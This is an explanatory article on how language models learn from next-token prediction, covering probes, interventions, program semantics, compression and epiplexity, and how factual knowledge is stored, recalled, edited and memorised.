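# What language models learn about the world and about programming languages from predicting the next token

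## What is a language model trained to do, and what would it mean for it to know a programming language?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do tools that complete code for programmers. Developers train these models to predict a huge amount of existing text, including a lot of source code. Although nobody writes the rules of Python or C into them, the trained models can produce factual statements, write working programs and often correctly predict what a given program will print.

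Researchers disagree about how to explain this. On one account, the model has stored many surface regularities about which words and symbols tend to follow which. On another, training has given it internal structure that corresponds to what the text is about, such as the position on a game board or the values of the variables in a running program. Programming languages are useful for testing the second account because researchers can check a model against exact definitions of their grammar and of how their programs behave.

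### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or symbols. A common word is usually one token, while a name such as `maxIter` may become two, `max` and `Iter`. The model receives each token as a number, the token's position in a fixed vocabulary, and not as letters.

During training, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next at each position in a text. The loss at that position is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits. Suppose the text is the three tokens `x = 2`, and the model gave probabilities of 1/8 to `x`, 1/2 to `=` and 1/4 to `2`. The losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. The loss is zero if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A model that spread its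 probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits at every position.

After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions in a large model) in the direction that lowers the average loss. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token, not whether a statement is true or a program runs, so when the training text contains a bug, the loss is lowest if the model predicts the bug.

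### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the design as a shared channel to which every component adds its output. The network first replaces each token with a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the list, and the version at a given token and layer is the hidden state there. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer computes

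```
new hidden state = old hidden state
                 + output of attention
                 + output of the feed-forward block
```

Attention moves information between positions. At every position, an attention head computes three shorter lists from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current hidden state. In the program `x = 2; y = x + 3`, attention could carry information about the `2` to the second `x`. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It transforms the information attention has brought in and, according to Barez and colleagues' summary of the evidence, often supplies stored facts.

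After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Anything the network computes about the text can affect the prediction only through hidden states, so most experiments on what models have learned examine those states.

### Base models and post-training

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Companies therefore put their models through post-training, which is further training on examples of instructions and replies, on people's preferences between replies, and on rewards, including rewards for code that passes tests.

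Most products have been trained both to predict the next token and with rewards, such as a reward for passing tests. That reward depends on what a program did when it ran, and next-token prediction on source code alone provides no such signal. A commercial assistant that traces a program correctly is therefore weak evidence about what prediction by itself teaches.

### Syntax and semantics

Knowing a programming language involves two quite different things. Syntax is the set of rules for which strings are well-formed programs. Semantics is the set of rules for what a program does when it runs. Two lines are enough to show both:

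```
x = 2
y = x + 3
```

A compiler begins by turning the text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts nest. For the second line the tree is

```
assignment
├── target: y
└── addition
    ├── x
    └── 3
```

The string `y = + x 3 =` has no tree in this language, so it is not a program. If we swap the two lines of the original, each line still has a tree, so the syntax allows the result. But the program fails when it runs, because the first line now uses `x` before `x` has a value.

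A program's state is the values of all its variables at one moment during a run. The example starts with an empty state, moves to {x: 2} after the first line and ends at {x: 2, y: 5}. This sequence of states is its execution trace. A program that takes input has one trace for each input, and *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces.

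What generates the trace is a list of small-step rules, each covering one elementary act of computation. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, illustrate the method with a toy language that has only assignment and addition. (LLM is short for large language model.) Their rule for completing an assignment, with one letter changed, is

```
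      σ′ = σ[n ↦ v]
  ──────────────────────
  ⟨n = v, σ⟩ → ⟨ε, σ′⟩
```

Here σ (sigma) is the program state, n is any variable name, v is any number, and ε is an empty program. The condition is above the line and the conclusion is below it. The rule means that if σ′ is the same as σ except that n has the value v, then running the statement "n = v" in state σ takes one step, leaves nothing more to run, and results in state σ′.

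The second line of the example needs three such steps. A lookup rule replaces `x` with 2, giving `y = 2 + 3`. The addition rule reduces this to `y = 5`. The assignment rule applies last and is the only one of the three that changes the state. A system that follows the semantics has to perform all three steps correctly and in order, but one that has processed this exact program many times could produce the 5 from memory.

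### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's hidden state at the end of the second line encodes the value of `y`. She runs the model on thousands of programs like this one, with different numbers, and saves the hidden states. She also executes the programs to get the true values. Then she trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the value from the hidden state, and tests it on programs she left out of training. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, while other probes have layers of their own.

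High probe accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden state, but not whether the model or the probe computed it. If the hidden state contains only a record of the tokens so far, a capable probe can learn to interpret the program itself, since its training labels are the right answers. Simple probes can have the same problem. Addition is linear, so if a hidden state encodes 2 and 3 separately, a linear probe can output 5 even if the model never added them.

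Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model that is not a transformer, for parts of speech. They also gave the probe a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, no structure in the language could help the probe, and it could only memorise them.

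| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the nonsense task shows that the larger one could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Correcting for this can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on the real task and on random labels was wider on the second.

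Not everyone agrees that probes should be simple. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports the argument that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. This is hard to dispute as a claim about information, but it makes the question nearly trivial for programs. A hidden state that preserved the full text of a program with no input would also contain the program's output in this sense, because the text determines the output. It matters how much computation is still needed to get the output from the hidden state, and measuring that requires simple probes or good controls.

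Jin and Rinard studied a small model that writes programs for a robot on a grid. To test whether its hidden states reflect what the programs mean, they kept the programs and hidden states, changed what each command does, reran the programs to get new program states, and trained a new probe on those. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old. A drop in accuracy suggests that the hidden states contain something that fits the original semantics. This is a better control for semantics than random labels, which destroy the program's structure along with its meaning.

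### Changing a hidden state

Even when a probe accurately reads information from a model, that doesn't show the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on prompts that set one key to a word, then a second key to another word, with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and finally asked for the first key's word. This task is similar to looking up a variable. On trials where the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong word from the list, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

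To test for use, researchers intervene: they change the hidden state and see whether the output changes as predicted. One way is removal. A linear probe reads along some direction *w* in the space of hidden states, so one can replace the hidden state *h* with

```
h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w
```

which has nothing left along that direction, and see whether predictions get worse. Another way is patching. Run the model on the example and again on a version that begins with `x = 7`, then copy the part of the hidden state that the probe reads as the value of `x` from the second run into the first. If the model's prediction for `y` moves from 5 to 10, it was using that part.

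Interventions tend to give much sparser results than probes do. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which studies a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, interventions identified only a few locations where the information under study affected the output, and they distinguished between locations far better than probing did. Belinkov describes one result in which shifting hidden states along a probe's direction improved a language model's subject-verb agreement, but another in which removing properties that probes read with high accuracy did not necessarily harm prediction much.

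*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a newer single-author preprint, goes further. It examined six Pythia models at eight publicly available snapshots each from the course of training. Probes could read the target property almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, and it made the answers worse in four of the others. The paper deserves limited weight because it tried one simple edit at one place in the network, and the direction that works well for reading a property may be the wrong one for changing it.

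A null result is generally weak evidence that a network does not use a piece of information, because the network may hold the same information in more than one place, as Barez and colleagues point out in their survey. Positive results also need care, because work cited in the survey shows that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to almost any causal explanation.

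### Three tests

Asking three narrower questions about each property of a programming language, and keeping the answers separate, is more useful than arguing about whether "know" is the right word.

- **Readout:** can a probe recover the property from the hidden states, with controls for what the probe does itself?
- **Use:** does changing the relevant part of the hidden state change the output in the way the property predicts?
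- **Unfamiliar cases:** does the model still apply the rule correctly where memory and habit would not give the right answer?

A language model has an internal model of a domain if its hidden states correspond to the domain's states and rules and it uses those hidden states to make predictions. This definition combines the first two tests and is close to some philosophers' criteria for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

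Yetman deliberately set conditions that do not require success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down still has a map, even though they get lost. Similarly, a language model could track the value of every variable but apply the wrong rule to those values, so having an internal model is not enough to know the language. This is why the test on unfamiliar cases is needed. It requires only the model's outputs, so researchers can run it on commercial systems whose hidden states they cannot see.

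A program can differ slightly from those in training, by using new numbers and variable names, or differ more, by being much longer. Thimmaiah and colleagues change the rules of the language, for instance by telling the model that `+` now means subtraction, so that `y = x + 3` should give −1 when `x` is 2. A model that answers 5 has followed the usual meaning of `+` instead of the rule it was given. It may still understand ordinary addition, so this failure counts more against the claim that a model can adopt a new semantics than against the claim that it has learned the usual one.

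## Why would predicting text require knowledge of what the text is about?

The best-known argument that predicting text requires knowledge of what it is about comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that the world and the people in it produce the statistics of text, so a system that compresses those statistics has to learn what causes them, including what people think and feel. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) quotes a simpler example he gave in 2019. A murder mystery names the criminal at some point, and a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it.

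We can show mathematically that knowing what produced a text can lower the loss. Whether training therefore gives a model this knowledge is an empirical question, and it does in some cases but not in others.

### The floor under the loss

The source of a text gives each possible next token some probability P, which depends on everything earlier in the text. The model gives it a probability Q. Averaged over many texts, the loss splits into two parts:

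```
expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P)   = − Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)
D(P‖Q) =   Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) )
```

H(P) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. D(P‖Q) is the divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q equals P.

Suppose programmers name a loop variable `i` half of the time, and `x` and `item` a quarter of the time each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that swaps the frequencies of `i` and `item` has an average loss of 1.75 bits. Training can remove only the extra 0.25 bits, which is the model's divergence from the true frequencies. Knowledge of the subject matter helps a model use the earlier text. If a previous line defines a shopping list, `item` becomes more likely, and a model that misses the connection has a higher divergence.

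Nobody knows the entropy of real text, which is the lowest average loss a model could reach when predicting it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an early estimate in 1951 by having a person guess the successive letters of an unfamiliar passage. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports losses for two large models on excerpts from a varied text collection. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 0.54 bits per byte (roughly, per English letter), and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.55. Badger and Neligeorge consider it computationally infeasible at present to estimate the entropy accurately from models of this kind, so it is unclear how far below 0.54 bits a better model could get.

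### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's word "compress" has an exact meaning here. In the earlier example, a model gave the three tokens of `x = 2` probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, for a total loss of 6 bits. Arithmetic coding uses the same probabilities to store the text as a number between 0 and 1. It starts with the whole interval, gives every possible first token a slice as wide as its probability, and keeps the slice for `x`, which is 1/8 wide. It divides that slice in the same way for the second token and keeps the half for `=`, which is 1/16 wide. The third token leaves a slice 1/64 wide, and a number inside it can be written in about six binary digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the tokens from that number. Apart from rounding, the code is less than two bits longer than the total loss, however long the text is.

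Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. Lowering a model's loss is therefore the same task as compressing text into fewer bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applied this to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the data. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the compressed text and the parameters together were 14 times as large as the original.

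The equivalence between prediction and compression does not show that good compression involves understanding, because any compressor is also a predictor. The file compressor gzip works largely by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and Delétang and colleagues used it to generate text without adding any knowledge to it. Whether a system understands text depends on how it reaches a low loss, and gzip's method may not be able to reach very low losses.

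Some evidence links lower loss to greater ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web text, code and mathematics papers, then compared this with their scores on 12 benchmarks. For each area, including Python programming, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95 across models from different organisations. But larger models with more training data tend to do better at everything, and a correlation cannot show whether any of them has an internal model of what the text describes.

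### What one right answer is worth

Knowledge that greatly improves one prediction may barely lower a model's average loss. Suppose a transcript of a Python session contains the line `len("hello")`, which returns the number of characters in the string, and the next token is the output, `5`. A model that has learned only which outputs are common might give `5` a probability of 0.15, a loss of 2.74 bits. A model that counts the letters might give it 0.98, a loss of 0.03 bits. Counting lowers the loss at this token by 2.71 bits, but if one token in a million is of this kind, it lowers the average loss by less than three millionths of a bit.

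By comparison, if learning when to close a bracket lowers the loss by half a bit on one token in fifty, the average loss falls by 0.01 bits, about 3,700 times as much. Since training minimizes the average loss, we should expect models to learn frequent patterns early and rare ones late, if at all.

Over ten trillion tokens of training text, counting letters saves a total of 27 million bits, far more than it takes to write down a program that counts them. But a batch of four million tokens would contain only about four examples where counting helps, and their effect on the parameters competes with that of everything else in the batch. A model probably has a better chance of learning a rare skill that also helps elsewhere, as counting characters helps with lining up the columns of a table.

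The model may not need to count letters. `hello` may well be a single token, in which case the model never receives its individual letters. A memorised list of the lengths of common words would save the same 2.71 bits as counting, and the two methods would give different answers only for strings missing from the list.

Finzi and colleagues observed this order of learning, with the simpler method first, in a small experiment. Their data came from random processes with eight symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The model received a table of the probabilities for what follows each symbol, with the entries for some symbols missing, and then predicted a sequence of 512 symbols. When a symbol's entry was missing, the model could predict well only by estimating the probabilities from what had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. The model first learned to use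 the table, and only later to estimate the missing entries. By the end of training, its loss matched the theoretical value for doing both.

Predicting a text can require abilities that producing it did not. The program that generated the sequences never estimated anything, because it had the full table. Similarly, the author of a murder mystery can choose the killer first and then write the clues, while the reader has to infer the killer from them.

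### Histories with different futures

Sutskever's argument is about the token that comes next, but good prediction also requires information that does not affect the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal chances), over and over. An observer who knows the rule but joins partway through has to infer which of the three steps comes next. Call the steps Zero, One and Random. After each digit, the observer updates the probability of each step by Bayes' rule:

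```
new belief in step j  ∝  Σᵢ (belief in step i)
                            × Pr(print this digit and move to j | i)
```

The sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to one.

At the start, the observer gives each step a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. Zero could not have printed it. One would certainly have printed it, which gives a weight of 1/3 to Random coming next. Random would have printed it half of the time, which gives a weight of 1/6 to Zero coming next. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. Suppose the second digit is 0. Zero would certainly have printed it, which gives a weight of 1/3 to One coming next. Random would have printed it half of the time, which gives a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 to Zero coming next. The observer now considers One and Zero equally likely to come next.

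| Digits so far | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 1 following 100 and 0 following 010. An observer who had treated 10 and 01 as equivalent because they gave the same prediction could not tell which digit would follow.

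A predictor can safely merge two histories only if every possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only its hidden state, so that state provably has to keep everything about the past that bears on the future if the network is to predict optimally. A transformer, however, can look back at earlier tokens. It could ignore the difference between 10 and 01 at first and return to it when the third digit arrives. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and they treated it as a hypothesis to test.

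They also trained small transformers on data from more complicated sources. One source has three hidden steps and prints the letters A, B and C. An observer's belief about which step the source is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one step. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear probe from the transformer's hidden states, each made of 64 numbers, to these beliefs, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal.

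When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not simply an effect of fitting a shape to a lot of numbers. The pattern also appeared gradually during training, and a map fitted to only 20% of the inputs reproduced it on the rest.

Another source prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, and many lead to the same next-token prediction, so this source can be used to test whether hidden states contain only that prediction. The hidden states contained more information than that. Distances between the beliefs read from them matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.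 A linear map could recover the beliefs only from all the layers together, because the beliefs were spread over several layers.

This is good evidence that the beliefs can be read from the network, for sources with three to five hidden steps and two or three tokens. The study did not test whether the network carries out the belief updates. Shai and colleagues note that a hand-built transformer solves the two-digit task perfectly without the linear layout, so that layout is not necessary for perfect prediction.

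### A position nobody mentions

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines the same question for a source that generates walks on a grid. A walker starts on one square, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish on a given square. The source picks at random among all the paths that do this. The text lists only the moves, without squares or coordinates.

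Suppose the walker has to return to its start and has so far gone right four times, up once and down once. It is four squares to the right of the start with 14 steps left. The best prediction for the next move is 41% left, 23% up, 23% down and 13% right. The order of the six moves doesn't affect these probabilities, because they depend only on the walker's position and the number of steps left.

The trained transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Just after the first attention layer, three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variation in their hidden states: the walker's two coordinates, each divided by the number of steps taken, and the logarithm of the number of steps.

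The attention head gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. Each move contributes a direction, with left opposite to right and up opposite to down, so the average of the contributions is the position divided by the number of steps, regardless of the order of the moves.

The researchers also trained models on walks with two possible endpoints, and on walks with obstacles. With the obstacles, the same prediction was correct on three different squares, although different walks could follow. The hidden states still distinguished the squares. After attention, the similarity between the hidden states of well-trained models was 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for models trained on different kinds of walk. The similarity dropped sharply after the feed-forward block, which turns position into a prediction for one particular kind of walk.

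Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same data reached the same loss. Probes could also read position and time from their hidden states, but these were mixed with other information rather than forming a separate stage. The researchers' explanation is that attention makes position easy to compute, so a transformer ends up with an explicit map whether or not the next step requires all of it. They did not test any of the models on a changed distribution of walks.

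### Does prediction force a model to learn these things?

Only if training reached the lowest possible loss, and if only one kind of hidden state could achieve it. Neither is true in general.

The loss depends on the probabilities a model gives, not on how the model computes them. The transformers and recurrent networks trained on grid walks computed the same probabilities in different ways. A model could predict the result of `len("hello")` equally well by using a list of word lengths or by counting the letters. The loss constrains large models even less, because two models whose average losses agree to several decimal places can differ completely on a rare kind of token. For example, a model trained on taxi routes can predict most turns well without a coherent street map.

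The loss also weights each situation by how often the source produces it. If the training text never uses `+` to mean subtraction, how the model would handle such a language doesn't affect the loss. Even a perfect predictor of existing text could therefore fail the tests in which Thimmaiah and colleagues change what the operators mean.

The mathematics of entropy doesn't limit how long a predictor can calculate. A trained network has a fixed number of layers and a limited amount of training, so it can fail to find a simple rule that fully determines its data.

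### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues build this limit into the measurement of information. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

```
length of the program  +  expected bits needed to encode X with it
```

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The bits still needed to encode the data are its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such an observer. For example, a short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, but no fast method can predict that output without the starting value. For an observer with limited time, the output therefore has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

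Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The area is small if the loss never falls, or falls at once and stays flat, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, which means the network has absorbed a lot from the data. This estimate is not rigorous and is typically several times higher than the one from their stricter method, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

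The researchers tried this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. They gave language models random rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict what each row would be 48 steps later.

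| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

In all three cases the first row determines the final row, so the ordinary entropy is zero and all of the loss is divergence. Training did not reduce this loss for rule 30, even though the "underlying reality" was only eight bits long and fully determined every answer. This is a counterexample to the claim that prediction forces a model to learn what produced its data. The difficulty seems to be the amount of computation, because in a separate experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, a model did learn to predict the result from the starting row.

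For Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that first wrote out the intermediate rows, much like a chain of thought. Above a certain amount of training compute, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their epiplexity fell, probably because they had found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. With less compute, the direct models did better and absorbed more information. The researchers suggest that the direct models had learned about shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide, which would give an approximate answer without running every step. This is a conjecture, because the patterns a model has learned can't be identified from a loss curve.

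A program may run for millions of steps, but a model that gives the program's output immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute it. For long runs, the model may gain more from learning what such programs usually produce than from learning the rules of the language.

The order of the text also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough compute, the models that received the position first had a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. With little compute there was no difference, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics that both formats share. So a lower loss on one dataset than on another does not necessarily mean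 that a model has learned more. This does not conflict with Huang and colleagues' correlation, which comes from comparing different models on the same text.

The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. The models that had received the position first were clearly better at judging how far ahead one side was, but no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, which may not be the structure a particular task requires.

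## What facts about the world do models take from text, and how are they stored?

When a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer must come from its parameters, because the prompt only names the tower. By contrast, a model can work out the value of `y` in `y = x + 3` from the rest of the program. Researchers have traced facts like the tower's location through the layers of several models and measured how many facts a model can hold.

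### How a fact enters the parameters

Suppose the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" appears in the training text and the model gives `Paris` a probability of 1/16 at that point, a loss of 4 bits. The training procedure pushes the score of every token k in the vocabulary by an amount proportional to

```
(1 if k is the actual next token, otherwise 0) − Q(k)
```

where Q(k) is the probability the model gave to k. The push on `Paris` is +15/16. If `London` had a probability of 1/8, the push on it is −1/8. These pushes pass back through the layers and slightly change the parameters that contributed to the scores. Once the model gives `Paris` a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02 and learning almost stops.

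Training a model to predict `Paris` after a mention of the Eiffel Tower does not directly make it more likely to predict the Eiffel Tower after a mention of Paris.

### From the name to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual statements. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times:

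1. They ran it normally and saved all the hidden states.
2. They added random noise to the input vectors for the subject's name (here, the Space Needle). This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.
3. They kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the first run.

Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Restoring only a feed-forward block's output on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties they have stored about it, which attention in later layers copies to the end of the prompt.

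Geva, Bastings and colleagues revised this account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They describe a three-step process, which can be illustrated with the Eiffel Tower.

First, the early layers combine the tokens of the subject's name and add a lot of information associated with the subject to the hidden state at the name's last token. To see this information, the researchers converted hidden states into token scores as if they were final-layer states. GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" gave high scores to `Marvel`, `armor` and `Stark`. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early feed-forward blocks cut this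 share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Second, information about the question ("is in") reaches the last position of the prompt. When the researchers stopped that position from attending to the words outside the name, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the name had the most effect in later layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60%.

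Third, attention at the last position picks out the property that the question asks for. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention output in at least one layer scored the final answer above every other token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it rather than copying the top item. In 30% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39% for GPT-J, the parameters of an attention head also linked the subject to the answer, so attention itself seems to store some facts.

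Later work supports the general route from name to properties to answer, but suggests that where facts are stored varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), restoring hidden states had its largest effect in early feed-forward blocks for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but in early attention for Qwen-based models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes hand-built transformers in which either a feed-forward block or attention alone selects the right property. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading commercial models.

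### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts. They treated one matrix W in a feed-forward block as a lookup table, in which multiplying W by a key vector k for the subject gives a value vector v for its properties. They computed a key k\* for the Space Needle, searched for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and replaced W with

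```
W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ        where  Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ( (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k* )
```

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises which keys usually occur, and including it keeps the change to other facts small.

On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. Ordinary further training of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score is not strong evidence for the lookup-table account. On a harder and more informative test with false statements, the edits carried over to other phrasings without affecting other subjects, while the competing methods failed at one or the other.

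Successfully editing a fact does not show where the model originally stored it. Hase and colleagues, cited by Geva and colleagues, changed facts by editing weights outside the places where such methods had located them. Facts also do not map one-to-one onto neurons, because models represent far more features than they have neurons and so spread each feature over many of them, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) notes.

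### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity to store facts using up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a work city determined by the employer. Storing one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and storing all of a person's details, including a random pronoun, takes about 48 bits. A model can't infer the random details from anything else, so if it gets them right it must have stored them. The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

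Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold just under four million of these people, including the bits needed for their names. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Models without feed-forward blocks also stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances, which is further evidence that attention can store facts.

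When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models stored 20 times less about rarer facts, those that appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A web address at the start of a page might help a model in the same way.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode them must come from memorisation. As the researchers added data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models in their table of capacities had between 80,000 and 7 million parameters.

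The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits include everything a model retains about the exact sequence of tokens, measured with data chosen to fill the model completely. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits include only the facts. Their models also had to learn how the sentences express those facts, and the count excludes any memory of which of several wordings appeared in a biography. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits, which is a reasonable rough guide to size but doesn't mean that a model can store 3.6 bits of usable facts per parameter.

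It is even harder to say how much real knowledge a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but this depends on their guess that those texts contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, a large database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

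A model can't store most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit per 500 tokens. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

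### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether each biography kept the same wording or was reworded each time. But an earlier part of their series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found that models could memorise biographies that appeared in only one wording and still fail to answer questions about them, even after training on questions about other people. Rewording the biographies and reordering their sentences during training made the facts retrievable.

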